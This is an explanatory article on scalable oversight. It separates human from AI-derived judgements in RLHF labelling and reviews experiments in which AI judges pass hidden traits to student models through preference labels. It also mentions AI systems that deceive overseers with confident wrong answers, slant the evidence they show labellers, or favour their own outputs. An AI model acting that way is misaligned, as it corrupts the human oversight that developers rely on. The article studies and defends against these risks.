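# Telling human judgements from AI judgements in scalable oversight

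## What are authentic and derivative judgements?

Scalable oversight is a family of methods that use AI systems to help people supervise other AI systems on work that people could not fully check alone. Some researchers call it amplified oversight, and *Human-AI Complementarity*, by Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, treats the two names as equivalent. Every method collects judgements, such as that one answer is better than another or that an agent's plan is unsafe. Some judgements come from people, some from AI systems, and some from people helped by an AI system.

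The words "authentic" and "derivative" describe where a judgement came from. Roughly, a judgement is authentic if a person worked it out and derivative if an AI did, even if a person clicked the button. This definition fails once AI systems help people judge. To see why, it helps to know what developers do with judgements.

### How human judgements train a language model

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. This makes it fluent, but it also reproduces the text's patterns, including harmful ones, so developers train it further on people's judgements. The dominant method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides it into four steps. First, paid workers, called annotators or labellers, rank several of the model's outputs by some criterion, such as harmfulness. Second, if more than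 one person ranked the same outputs, the developers combine the rankings, for instance by majority. Third, they use the rankings to train a separate model, called the reward model, which can score any output, including ones no person has read. Fourth, they adjust the language model to produce high-scoring outputs more often.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether it is safe to take ibuprofen while on warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting. A labeller sees two answers. Answer A says that an ordinary dose is fine if taken with food. Answer B says that the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding, and that the user should ask a doctor or pharmacist first. B is the better answer. If the labeller picks it, her choice becomes a preference label, a record of which of two AI outputs a judge preferred.

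The label may record only which answer the labeller preferred, not how strongly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on the method, describes interfaces where the labeller marks a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", and early work that used an eight-point scale, which rules out ties. In that early work and in other projects, developers reduced the mark to A or B before training the reward model. The label is also only comparative. Lambert notes that the chosen answer need not be correct, and that a model can learn from a pair in which both answers are wrong.

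The usual arithmetic, which goes by the name of the Bradley–Terry model, is short. The reward model gives the answers scores r(A) and r(B), and the gap between the scores serves as a prediction about the labeller:

P(labeller prefers B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(B) − r(A))))

The probability is 50% if A and B have equal scores, and about 88% if B scores two points higher. Training shifts the scores to make the labels in the dataset more probable.

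The formula doesn't depend on who made the choice. The same choice affects the scores in the same way whether it came from a pharmacist, a bored stranger or another AI system, unless the developers record the source and use that information. The reward model also predicts human verdicts. During the last step of training, its scores replace the verdicts of the labeller, who never reads most of what the language model writes.

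### How AI judges took over much of the labelling

When developers trained the first models with RLHF, they had to use human labels because people were the only source of reliable feedback, according to *Lecture 7* of Lambert's RLHF course. Human labels are expensive. Lambert outlines a smaller data contract, worth around $500,000, in which a vendor delivers weekly batches for about six weeks and the buyer expects to throw out more of the early batches than of the later ones.

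The alternative was the AI judge, a language model that gives verdicts in place of a person. The best-known early version is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022. People write a list of principles, the "constitution". A model critiques and revises draft answers using those principles, and the revised answers become training data. A model then compares pairs of answers against the principles, and its choices become preference labels for RLHF. *Synthetic Data*, Manning's summary of Lambert's chapter on AI-made training data, describes this as the earliest large-scale use of such data for RLHF and says it led to much of today's practice.

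The general name for the approach is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) defines it as replacing or supplementing human judgements with AI feedback based on a human-written constitution, and notes that it has worked even when the model giving feedback and the one being trained started out the same. People still exercise judgement, but they do so earlier, when they write the constitution. For example, a person decided that the constitution should tell a model to protect a user's health, but an AI judged that answer B protects it better than answer A.

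Constitutional AI was an early example of training on AI feedback. Lambert dates the broad success of AI-made data in this kind of training to GPT-4-class models, since weaker ones such as Llama 2 and GPT-3.5-Turbo were not reliable enough. Developers have since extended the idea to rubrics, which are lists of criteria that an AI judge uses to score answers to a particular prompt. Manning describes the common compromise as a hybrid in which AI judges do most of the judging and people take the hard or sensitive cases. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and that as of 2026 no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and an account of how the developers collected it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites the economic shift towards AI feedback as a further reason to doubt that human feedback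 will keep working as a corrective.

### When people cannot check the work

Developers replaced people on easy comparisons because of cost, but scalable oversight is concerned with hard ones. The labeller with the warfarin question could settle it with a minute's reading. A hard comparison might be between two sixty-page reviews of every published trial of the drug combination that use different statistical methods and reach opposite conclusions. She could still choose one, and her choice would enter the dataset as a preference label, but it would mostly reflect which review looked more competent. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) makes this point about open-ended research tasks, where human approval "does not indicate correctness".

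Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's thinking in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They expect the difficulty to grow as the gap between the system and its overseer widens. They see no fundamental barrier that would stop AI systems at human level, so for sufficiently powerful systems their approach has AI do part of the overseeing. One failure they have in mind is a system that confidently gives wrong answers that survive human scrutiny, even though it has the information to tell that they are wrong.

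Alignment still depends on human judgement. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues find human judgements at every stage of alignment training, from curating the data to auditing and monitoring finished systems. They see the central challenge as amplifying those judgements so that they stay reliable. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) say that oversight today "bottoms out in human judgement". The methods they list include AI critics that point out flaws to a human judge; amplification, in which a person splits a hard question into parts for AI helpers to answer; and debate, in which two AIs argue opposite sides before a judge.

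In all of these, one AI system produces the work and another helps the person assess it, so it is quite unclear what it means for the person to have judged the work.

### Five grades of AI involvement

Here are five ways the label "B preferred" could come about for the original warfarin question and its two short answers, ordered from least to most AI involvement.

1. An unaided verdict. The labeller reads both answers, relies on what she knows or can look up for herself, and picks B.
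2. A verdict after AI-gathered evidence. An assistant fetches the warfarin leaflet and an entry from a guide to drug interactions. It offers no opinion on the two answers. She reads the documents and picks B.
3. A verdict after an AI's suggestion. The screen shows "B is better", perhaps with an explanation, before she chooses. She picks B.
4. A predicted verdict. The labeller never sees the pair. A model that learned from her past choices outputs that she would pick B.
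5. A verdict from written principles. The model receives the two answers and a rule, for example that it should prefer the answer that better protects the user's health. It outputs B. What any particular labeller would have thought plays no part.

The dataset looks the same in all five cases.

Predicted verdicts and verdicts from principles are easy to confuse because an AI produces both. A prediction can be checked by showing the labeller the pair and asking for her verdict. A verdict from principles is judged against the wording of the principles, so her disagreement does not show that the model misapplied them. The reward model in ordinary RLHF also produces predictions, although it usually predicts the verdicts of a pooled labeller rather than those of any one person. So even a developer who buys every preference label from people, and manages to ensure that each is unaided, trains the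 language model on predicted verdicts.

Real interfaces often fall between the grades. Shi and colleagues gave some of their raters three candidate answers from a model, each with a short rationale, in random order and with the model's confidence hidden. This is more than evidence, since each candidate is a possible verdict with an argument for it, but less than a single recommendation. In another arrangement, the model split each question into subtasks, filled in the ones where its confidence was high as suggestions that the rater could edit, and left the rest blank. This was meant to let people supply what the model lacked. But on one set of factual questions about different cultures, the model supplied answers for 96% of the subtasks, and in 86.5% of sessions it left nothing blank. Those raters were mostly reviewing a model's answers, so they were much closer to the labeller who sees "B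 is better" than the design would suggest.

### Definitions

Neither "authentic judgement" nor "derivative judgement" has a settled definition in the literature on scalable oversight. Researchers more often write of human and AI feedback, or of assisted and unassisted raters, and those terms describe the set-up and leave open how a particular verdict came about. Some working definitions:

- An authentic judgement is a verdict that a person reached by their own assessment and that no AI verdict settled for them.
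- A derivative judgement is a verdict that an AI produced, or that a person adopted from an AI.
- An assisted judgement is a person's verdict formed with AI-supplied evidence, arguments or suggestions. It may turn out authentic or derivative.
- A source label is a record of whether a person or an AI gave a judgement and, in fuller versions, what AI help the person had.

The unaided verdict on warfarin is authentic, and the predicted verdict and the verdict from principles are derivative. The two grades in the middle are assisted. A labeller who reads the leaflets and makes up her own mind gives an authentic judgement with help. One who sees the suggestion "B is better" may give either an authentic or a derivative judgement, depending on how she uses it.

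A judgement is authentic if a person made the assessment and no AI verdict settled it, whether or not the judgement is correct. A labeller who wrongly picks answer A because it sounds friendly and confident has still given an authentic judgement. If an AI judge correctly picks B, its judgement is derivative. Authentic judgements can also depend on other people's opinions. Coyne describes one conception of the labeller's job, which he calls extension, on which labellers should answer as they think the system's designers would, and the designers may overrule them at will. A labeller who works this way is guessing at the designers' opinion, but her judgement is authentic because she made the assessment herself.

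A source label describes circumstances that somebody could have logged, but authenticity depends on how the person reached the verdict. Shi and colleagues collected at least three ratings for each of 3,957 questions under each of three conditions, one unassisted and two assisted, for a total of 35,613 judgements from 416 people. Because they kept the conditions apart, each rating has in effect a fairly full source label. But the label on an assisted rating doesn't show whether the rater weighed the model's candidates or just took one. A label can also be wrong. If the labeller pastes both warfarin answers into a chatbot in another window and clicks whatever it recommends, the judgement may well be recorded as "human, unaided". Derivative judgements that enter a dataset as authentic ones are called contamination.

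### Four tests of whether a verdict is the person's own

Philipp Koralus, a philosopher who gave a keynote lecture on AI at the University of Oxford, described the general problem as a trade-off between agency, the power to reach one's goals, and autonomy. People get more done the higher up in their chain of judgement they let AI assist, but at some point what looks like their judgement is no longer theirs, and they lose autonomy. That point is harder to locate. There are at least four ways to look for it, and they do not always give the same result.

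The simplest test, the entry test, is to check who entered the verdict. It needs only a log, provided that people are who they claim to be, and it separates a labeller's click from an AI judge's output. But a labeller who approves every AI suggestion without reading the answers also passes.

The counterfactual test is whether the labeller would have reached the same verdict without the AI. Researchers can estimate this for a group by comparing people who had help with people who did not, and such comparisons do find that help changes verdicts. It is much harder to estimate for one labeller and one pair of answers, because the labeller can't judge the pair for the first time both with and without help. The test is also ambiguous, because "without the AI" could mean without its suggestion or without anything it supplied, including the leaflets.

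The philosophy of autonomy offers an endorsement test, which asks whether the person would stand by the verdict after learning what part the AI played. John Christman, in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), proposed something close to this for desires. On his account, a desire is a person's own if they did not resist the way it developed, or would not have resisted had they paid attention to the process, so long as nothing was clouding their reflection and they were not deceiving themselves. Applied to verdicts, this means a verdict can be influenced by others and still be the person's own. Koralus similarly says that another party's questions in a well-conducted philosophical discussion may change his view, and the view remains his own. On this approach, the labeller who learned about bleeding risks from an AI-fetched leaflet still reached her own verdict, provided she would not object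 if she found out how the leaflet reached her.

The reasons test comes from the debate about moral testimony, which is about what, if anything, is missing when someone believes that an act is wrong only because another person told them so. Alison Hills, in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), argued that such a person may know that the act is wrong without understanding why. For Hills, understanding is a set of abilities, including explaining in one's own words why the act is wrong and drawing the right conclusion about a similar case. The labeller passes the test if she can give reasons for B beyond the AI's say-so. One way to check is to replace ibuprofen with naproxen, another painkiller of the same class with much the same risk alongside warfarin. She should be able to reach the same verdict in the new case if she understood why B was better, rather than only accepting the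 AI's suggestion.

This last idea needs some caution when applied to factual judgements. Relying on moral testimony seems puzzling compared with taking an expert's word on ordinary facts, such as whether two drugs interact, which most people don't find odd. The leaflet is itself testimony, so a test that demanded reasons beyond all testimony would rule out almost every factual judgement. Oversight needs a narrower test that excludes only the AI's testimony.

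Consider five labellers, all of whom enter "B preferred" themselves, so that the entry test passes all of them.

| The labeller | Same verdict without the AI? | Would stand by it? | Reasons beyond the AI's say-so? | Under the definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| knew of the interaction, then saw the suggestion "B is better" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Authentic |
| leaned towards A, then read the leaflets that an AI fetched | No | Yes | Yes | Authentic |
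| leaned towards A, then took the suggestion because the AI knows more pharmacology than she does | No | Yes | No | Derivative |
| liked B for its careful tone, then saw the suggestion | Yes | Yes | Barely | Authentic |
| leaned towards A, then read documents that the AI had picked only to favour B | No | No | Yes | Authentic, uncomfortably |

The labeller who changed her mind after reading honestly chosen leaflets fails the broad form of the counterfactual test, because her answer would be different without the material the AI supplied. That shouldn't count against her, since evidence is supposed to change people's minds. The definition of an authentic judgement therefore excludes only verdicts that an AI's verdict settled, and the AI gave her no verdict to adopt.

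The labeller who defers to the AI on pharmacology is in some ways the most reasonable of the five. She knows her limits, has grounds to trust the adviser she picked, and would say so if asked. Philosophers of autonomy would have few objections to her deferring. But her judgement is derivative, because it adds nothing to the AI's verdict except her confidence in the AI. Similarly, if a model predicts her verdict perfectly, the label is exactly what she would have entered, even though she hasn't assessed anything herself.

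The labeller who liked B's tone would have reached the same verdict from either her own leaning or the AI's suggestion alone. Under the definitions, her verdict is authentic because the suggestion did not settle it, but someone who puts more weight on understanding could fairly call it empty. Such cases will be common wherever an AI's suggestions are usually right and people's first impressions usually agree with them.

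The last row shows a weakness in the definition. The AI gave no verdict, and the labeller reasoned for herself and can explain her choice, but she would want to start again if she learned how the AI had picked the documents. Only the endorsement test identifies this problem, and it relies on a fact about the AI's selection that she may be unable to discover. Tightening the definition to exclude slanted evidence would require a standard for fair selection, since every search tool selects some documents over others. Koralus doubts that a sequence of questions alone could distinguish a philosopher from a sophist, because the difference is whether the questioner is seeking the truth. If he is right, even a complete log of what the AI showed the labeller might not be enough to determine whether her verdict was her own.

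## Why does it matter whether a person or an AI made the judgement?

Suppose a model could predict every verdict the labeller would give, including her choice between the two warfarin answers. Developers could stop asking her and still train the reward model on the same labels. Whether the developers would lose anything depends on why they wanted her verdict.

### Three reasons to ask a person

Coyne distinguishes three roles for labellers. In one, extension, they answer on the designers' behalf. Coyne finds this role in OpenAI's 2022 work on InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF to follow instructions. The researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they marked down applicants for the labelling job who agreed with them less than 75% of the time.

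A labeller's verdict can also be evidence that gives the designers a reason to change their minds. If it is evidence about a fact, such as whether two drugs interact, the designers should look for labellers who know the subject. Labellers need no expertise when their verdicts are evidence about what a community thinks, such as whether people find a word offensive, as long as they are a fair sample of that community, as in a poll. Coyne's example is Anthropic's 2022 work on RLHF, where the researchers let labellers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not screen them for agreement.

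Finally, labellers can have authority, so that their verdicts give the designers a reason to act even if those verdicts aren't evidence that anything is true. Coyne doesn't think that a lone labeller has this authority just because she has the job. A group, which he compares to a "mini-legislature", might have it if it is a random or representative selection of the population and the designers have agreed to let it decide, though he concedes that designers seldom agree to this explicitly.

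Coyne thinks the right role depends on the question, and a single preference label often combines answers to several questions. The labeller may prefer answer B because it is right about bleeding, because she likes its careful tone, or because she thinks chatbots should send people to a pharmacist. He recommends that developers collect separate judgements on each question from people suited to answer it.

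### Could a prediction do the same job?

Coyne applies his three roles to Constitutional AI, but he does not ask whether an accurate prediction of a labeller's verdict could replace the verdict itself. The answers here are inferences from his account.

If the labeller's role is to extend the designers' judgement, all that matters about her verdict is whether it matches theirs. A model that predicted the designers' verdicts could therefore do the same job at lower cost. It wouldn't need to predict the labeller's verdicts, which only approximate the designers'.

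A perfect prediction of a person's verdict is exactly as reliable about the facts as the verdict itself. If she is wrong about drug interactions a quarter of the time, the prediction will be too, and an AI that looks up the interaction would be more useful than one that imitates her.

Imperfect predictions have a further problem, because developers often rely on having many labellers. Coyne cites Condorcet's jury theorem, under which a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, provided that voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong. Suppose a model predicts each of 100 labellers correctly on 95% of pairs. If its mistakes fall on different pairs for different labellers, they will rarely change the majority verdict. If they fall on the same pairs for every labeller, the predicted majority will be wrong on 5% of pairs however many labellers the model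 simulates, even though its accuracy for each labeller is still 95%.

An AI's prediction of what a community thinks is like a forecast of a poll. It can be very accurate, but somebody has to poll real people from time to time to find out whether opinion has changed.

An accurate prediction of a judgement doesn't have the authority of the judgement itself. An election forecast doesn't put anyone in office, however accurate it is, because a vote counts because of who cast it. Similarly, designers can learn what a representative group thinks from a perfect prediction of what it would decide, but the group still hasn't made the decision.

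| Question | Role that Coyne recommends | Could an accurate prediction replace the human verdict? |
|---|---|---|
| Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? | Extension, perhaps mixed with evidence | Yes, if it predicts the designers |
| Is its advice on a medication dose correct? | Evidence about a fact | Yes, but a more accurate AI would be better still |
| Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular music? | Evidence about a community's views | Yes, until those views change |
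| Should it say who won the 2020 US election, or refuse to answer? | Authority | No, unless the representatives agreed to it |

The qualification about agreement matters because people often delegate their authority. In Collective Constitutional AI, a variation on Anthropic's method, a representative body of outsiders writes the principles and an AI applies them. Coyne describes the AI as extending that body's judgements. A legislature does something similar when it passes a law and leaves individual cases to officials.

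"Jury learning", a 2022 method that Coyne lists as a clear case of the authority role, is harder to fit. It models every annotator in a dataset and lets the developer choose which people or groups should determine the result, and in what proportions. The "jurors" who decide a new case are therefore predictions of how those annotators would judge it. This gives each group a definite share of influence, which may well be fairer than letting the majority outvote everyone else. But the developer picks the jury, and the annotators never see the case. On the stricter reading of authority, their influence is closer to that of survey respondents than voters.

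Most labellers are paid workers whom nobody selected to represent the public, so on Coyne's conditions they have no authority for an AI to take away. An AI would take away authority only where developers had set up a body of labellers to represent the public, or claimed to have one. Coyne warns of developers who present labellers as independent while keeping control themselves, which can make the labellers seem responsible for harm. A developer who described AI verdicts as the public's would be doing something similar.

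### The dispute over a predicted committee

In a forum post about the Google DeepMind team's work on human-AI complementarity, Bridgers, Jain and colleagues gave reasons for keeping people involved even once AI systems rate better than people do. One was that people are by definition more accurate than AI on the "slice" of data defined by human values. They thought AI systems might become good at predicting what people want in unfamiliar situations, but were unlikely to work it out in completely new ones without consulting anybody.

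A commenter replied that people do not have such direct access to their values. They answer differently in different contexts, and on reflection may reject an earlier answer or even prefer the result of some non-human process. If people were always accurate about their values, both the answer and its rejection would have to be right. The commenter also expected AI systems to become clever enough to predict what people will do in new contexts.

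The authors then narrowed their claim. They agreed that people can be wrong about their own values, for instance under time pressure. They meant that something is a human value only if people hold it, and that an action is not aligned with human values if no person would endorse it even under the best conditions for judging it. They also suggested better ways of consulting people than asking for quick preferences. For example, carefully chosen people could write a constitution by deliberating over a series of questions. An AI would turn their answers into a draft, they would criticise it, and the AI could point out where their criticisms contradicted what they had said earlier.

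The commenter accepted that information about human values comes from people, but not that people have to give the feedback themselves. A committee that reviews an AI's proposals is a physical system, so an AI that is good at predicting physical systems could predict the committee's feedback and use that instead. The committee wouldn't need to meet if the prediction were accurate. The commenter thought this might even be safer, since a real committee is more exposed to manipulation.

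According to the last reply, people would have to check whether the prediction was accurate, and keep checking, because values change and systems drift. People could contribute less if the checks went well, but a system might predict human values perfectly and still deceive its overseers.

The definitional claim supports the authors' case less than it first seems to. A voter is the only source of her own vote, but pollsters can estimate it without asking her. Likewise, people can be the source of all information about human values without having to judge every case. The appeal to the best conditions for judging makes this clearer, because no actual committee meets under those conditions. A tired committee's verdict and an AI's prediction are both estimates of what people would endorse on reflection, and the prediction could be closer. The authors' case depends instead on their question about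 checking and their distrust of the systems that would make the predictions.

The commenter's conclusion follows if the prediction is accurate, but checking that requires real committee meetings, though not necessarily many. If a committee considers 300 randomly chosen proposals and the prediction matches its verdict every time, statisticians can be 95% confident that the two would disagree on fewer than 1% of proposals of that kind. This result may not hold for proposals that an AI finds by searching for favourable predicted verdicts. The search will tend to find proposals on which the prediction is too generous, and a sample of ordinary proposals may contain none of them. The committee would have to judge the proposals that the search finds, and repeat this whenever the search improves.

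The committee's members also have to reach their verdicts themselves. If they ask the same AI what to think and adopt its answer, the prediction will match their verdict and the check will have tested nothing. This seems the strongest reason to care about the source of a judgement, and it applies even if you think AI systems should do nearly all of the judging. The fewer human verdicts a developer uses, the more it matters that each one came from a person, as recorded.

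The point about manipulation is weaker, because if a slanted presentation would sway the real committee, an accurate prediction must show that. An AI could also try out thousands of presentations on the predicted committee in the time the real one takes to read a single proposal.

### What can travel with an AI's verdict

Labels are also used to train other models, and an AI judge may influence those models in ways that don't depend on whether any particular verdict is right.

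Researchers first saw this kind of influence, which they call subliminal learning, in text that one model wrote for another to learn from. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) describes the usual experiment. A teacher model is told to love cats and writes sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers may become more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal, although no cat appears in the data. Researchers see this most consistently when teacher and student come from the same base model.

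A judge only picks between things that the student wrote, so it seems to have far less room to pass anything on than a model that writes text for the student to copy. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge can pass something on through its picks alone. They used one copy of Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, as the student and another as the judge. The student had no instruction about animals and wrote five continuations of each list of numbers. The judge had an instruction to love cats, lions or pandas. The researchers measured how much this instruction changed the probability that the judge assigned to each continuation. They labelled the continuation that the instruction favoured most as preferred and the one it favoured least as rejected, then trained the student on those pairs.

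Two other students served as comparisons. One trained on the same pairs with the labels swapped, which should make it favour the animal less if the labels carry the preference. The other trained on labels from a judge that was given no instruction about animals.

The strongest effects came from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a model on preference labels without a separate reward model. On the researchers' measure, the normal labels raised the student's preference for cats by 5.5 relative to the control, and the swapped labels lowered it by 7.9. The preference for lions rose by 9.5 and fell by 3.7, while the preference for pandas hardly changed, rising by 0.3 and falling by 1.1. Across many versions of the question, the student with normal labels gave the animal a higher probability than the student with swapped labels did 82% of the time for cats and 96% for lions,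 but only 52% for pandas, which is about chance.

They then ran a second round of training on fresh continuations from the trained students. When they simply fine-tuned the student on the preferred continuations, the gap between normal and swapped labels widened for all three animals, though this method had much smaller effects to begin with. With DPO the gap shrank for all three, so the preference does not always build up over rounds.

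The main limitation is how Magistrali and colleagues obtained the labels. An ordinary AI judge gives its choice as text, but they computed these labels by comparing the judge's internal probabilities with and without the animal instruction. When they had the judge choose between two continuations directly, the effect mostly disappeared. The student with normal labels then came out ahead of the one with swapped labels 0% of the time for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas, which is the reverse of what transmission would produce. A judge with the preference trained into its weights did better for lions and pandas but not for cats. The results show that preference labels can carry a trait between copies of one model, but they give little evidence that a typical AI judge's labels do.

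In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) moved closer to current training practice by using group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used method. The student makes several attempts at each prompt, eight in this case, and a judge scores them. Training then makes the attempts with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. The students were two very small models, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, and each had its own base model as judge. An instruction or fine-tuning gave the judge a favourite animal. The student wrote lists of invented words or of numbers, and its reward was the probability that the judge gave to the list. Magistrali and colleagues had in effect subtracted the scores of a neutral judge, but Kim and Choi did not. In Kim and Choi's set-up, that subtraction would have removed at least 96% of the judge's effect and left mostly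 the trait.

Such training changes a student in many ways, so they trained students in pairs. Both students in a pair started from the same weights and had the same prompts, but one had a judge that favoured elephants, for example, and the other had a judge that favoured tigers. They measured how far the two students' preferences moved apart. Two students, two ways of giving the judge its preference, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals made 48 combinations, but they dropped two because the student wrote too few valid lists. In 17 of the remaining 46, the student's preference shifted towards the judge's animal by a statistically reliable amount, after correction for the number of tests.

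The shifts were small. In a typical case, the relative probability of the two animals' names differed by about 7% between the paired students, and the largest reliable estimate is about 18%. The animals the students named when asked hardly changed. Kim and Choi found signs of a change in only two combinations, and neither would be statistically significant after correcting for the number of combinations they examined.

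Their best evidence about the cause comes from an intervention. In two combinations, they split the reward into a part the two judges agreed on and a part the judges differed on, then trained students on the agreed part alone. The students changed as much overall as before and kept to the required format, but the animal preference no longer transferred. The part the judges differed on, which had carried the preference, made up only a few per cent of the variation in the reward.

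"Preference" may overstate what passed between the models. The judges that scored invented words favoured strings containing letters from their animal's name. Those that scored numbers favoured larger or smaller ones, depending on the animal. Much of the number bias remained when the instruction told the judge to hate the animal instead of love it. In a follow-up with six combinations, transfer occurred in five when the judge was told to love the animal, in three when it was told to hate it, and in two when it had only read about it. So part of the effect comes from having the animal's name in the instruction, whatever the attitude.

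The effect depended heavily on the relationship between judge and student. No combination gave a reliable effect when the judge came from the other model family, and none of 16 tests with 8-billion-parameter judges did either, even when the judge came from the student's own family. The other judges' scores also carried traces of the animal, but on different lists, and these traces no longer moved the student in a consistent direction. That fits the earlier findings about a shared base model, although failing to detect an effect doesn't rule it out. Hu and colleagues mention recent work in which traits did pass between different models when the training prompts covered a wide range of subjects.

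Kim and Choi repeated the experiment with traits that a developer would have more reason to worry about. They instructed some judges to love being rude, harsh or persuasive, and the paired judges to love being polite, gentle or neutral. Six of the 12 combinations, each with 40 pairs of runs, showed a reliable shift at the end of training. The student moved towards the judge's trait in four of these and away from it in two. The clearest case was a Qwen student whose description of itself became harsher under the judge that loved harshness. This shift was large compared with the variation between runs, but it changed the student's implied choices by less than one percentage point.

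### Why reading the labels may not help

In these experiments the student wrote every list, and a person reading any pair would see only numbers or nonsense words. The trait is in the pattern of choices over the whole dataset. Suppose a judge picks the list with the larger numbers 51% of the time. Nobody could see this in a hundred labels, but over 30,000 pairs it produces about 300 more such choices than an even split would, which is more than three times the deviation that chance normally produces. An auditor could find it only if she thought to count how often the judge chose the larger numbers. Checking each verdict for correctness wouldn't help, since neither list is better than the other. In realistic data, the equivalent would be close calls between two acceptable answers.

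Auditors have better tools than reading the data. Hu and colleagues search for the instruction that would make a dataset most probable and have the model put it into words. When they tried this on numbers from a teacher model with a favourite animal, 18 of the 20 instructions they recovered named the right animal. They also recovered a hidden instruction that researchers had used to select a subset of real preference data. Kim and Choi took measurements before training that identified the combinations in which rudeness, harshness or persuasiveness would not transfer, but their method requires an auditor to name each trait in advance. Neither group tested its tools on the labels of an AI judge in commercial use.

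The label "AI" is too coarse for recording where a judgement came from. If the effect depends on which model did the judging, what instructions it had and whether it shares a base model with the student, a useful source label should include all three. It should also include them when a person enters a judgement derived from an AI's, because a labeller who adopts an AI's verdicts passes on whatever pattern is in them, even though the judgements are recorded as hers.

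Neither experiment included human labellers. People's choices have patterns too, and a model can learn them. But the transfer that Kim and Choi found relied on an accidental fit between the judge's scores and the student's internal workings. That fit was too weak to detect when the judge and student came from different families of language model. A person has even less in common with the student, so this kind of transfer seems unlikely with authentic human judgements, though nobody has ruled it out.

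### Judges that favour their own kind

A more familiar weakness of AI judges is self-preference, the tendency to rate their own answers above equally good ones from elsewhere. Magistrali and colleagues list it among the biases that studies from 2024 and 2025 have documented, along with excessive credit for answers that are similar in style to the judge's own or resemble its training data. Because models from the same developer may share much of their training data and write in a similar style, these other two biases could lead a judge to favour related models even if it cannot recognise its own work.

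In an extreme case from Kim and Choi's experiment, a student's own base model judged the student's lists. Its scores were almost identical to the probabilities that the student assigned to those lists, with a correlation of 0.98 for fine-tuned judges and 1.00 for judges given an instruction. This rewarded the student for writing what it was already likely to write, so its output became more typical and its rare responses became rarer. The effect follows from using probability as the score, and a judge that compares answers against written criteria may not behave the same way. But a developer who chooses a judge very close to the student risks getting scores that mostly measure how closely an answer resembles the student's typical output.

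Self-preference is a particular problem for oversight because the judge is most lenient towards mistakes it would make itself. Suppose a model has wrongly learned that an ordinary dose of ibuprofen is safe with warfarin. It may write answer A, and a judge from the same base model may approve it because of the same error. A pharmacist could be wrong about something else, but her errors have different causes. Developers can reduce the problem by using several unrelated judges, or by statistically correcting a judge's scores against verdicts known to be human.

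### Human labels have faults of their own

Human labels are still an imperfect standard. Coyne points out that many instructions leave labellers unsure what to judge. OpenAI told the InstructGPT labellers to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which does not settle whether to go by company policy, community standards or their own sense of the words. Two careful people may then disagree because they are answering different questions, and Coyne suspects that this partly explains why agreement between labellers is often low. Pools of labellers are also often unrepresentative, which can bias a model towards the labellers' opinions. All of these judgements may still be authentic. Some labellers may also sabotage the work, although Bridgers and colleagues note that institutions have much more experience of guarding against bad human actors than against scheming AI systems.

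Bridgers and colleagues measured how often people are wrong. They took 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini model and asked people working alone, with web search, whether each was accurate. The raters came from an online recruitment service and had no particular skill in fact-checking. They were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 87.7% for an AI rater that also searched the web. The scoring was a little hard on people because it counted "can't confidently assess" as an error. People also improved with practice, and raters from the same pool reached 82.7% in a later round.

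Taking the majority of several raters' judgements helped less than expected. If five people were each right 75% of the time, made their mistakes independently, and found all sentences equally hard, the majority would be right about 90% of the time. The actual majority was right 80.6% of the time, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence. People too tend to make mistakes on the same sentences, so adding more raters would not remove all the errors.

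Bridgers and colleagues treated the answers of a separate group of high-quality human raters as correct, so even the finding that the AI outperformed people depended on human judgement. The AI was also less accurate than people on the 280 sentences where it was least confident (60.5% compared with 71.3%).

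## What can developers do with reliable source labels?

Source labels are reliable if every verdict marked as human is authentic and the rest come from a known AI judge. With such labels, developers can use a small number of human verdicts to correct a large number of AI ones when measuring or training a model. They can also try to send each item to whichever judge is more likely to get it right.

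### Correcting an AI judge's average

Say developers want to know what share of a chatbot's answers to medical questions people would approve. Asking people about every answer is too expensive, and an AI judge's approval rate will be off if the judge is stricter or more lenient than people. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which statisticians introduced in 2023, uses a few human verdicts to estimate how far off it is. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, set out how it works for AI judges:

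1. The AI judge gives a verdict on every answer.
2. The developers draw a random sample of the answers, and people judge those as well.
3. For each answer in the sample, the developers subtract the person's verdict from the AI's, counting approval as 1 and rejection as 0. The average of these differences estimates how much too lenient the judge is.
4. They subtract that average from the AI judge's approval rate on the answers outside the sample.

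In symbols, the corrected estimate is

θ̂ = p̂ − (1/m) × Σ(Ŷⱼ − Yⱼ)

where p̂ is the AI judge's approval rate on the large set, m is the number of answers in the sample, and Ŷⱼ and Yⱼ are the AI's and the person's verdicts on answer j.

The method needs no assumption about the AI judge's errors, which can be large and systematic, but it does depend on how developers choose the sample. If people judge only the hard cases, as in the hybrid arrangements that many developers use, the average gap on those cases will probably exaggerate the judge's error on the rest. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) describes related methods that allow unequal sampling, provided that developers control and know each item's chance of selection. If a hard answer had a 50% chance and an easy one had 5%, each easy answer in the sample would count ten times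 as much as each hard one.

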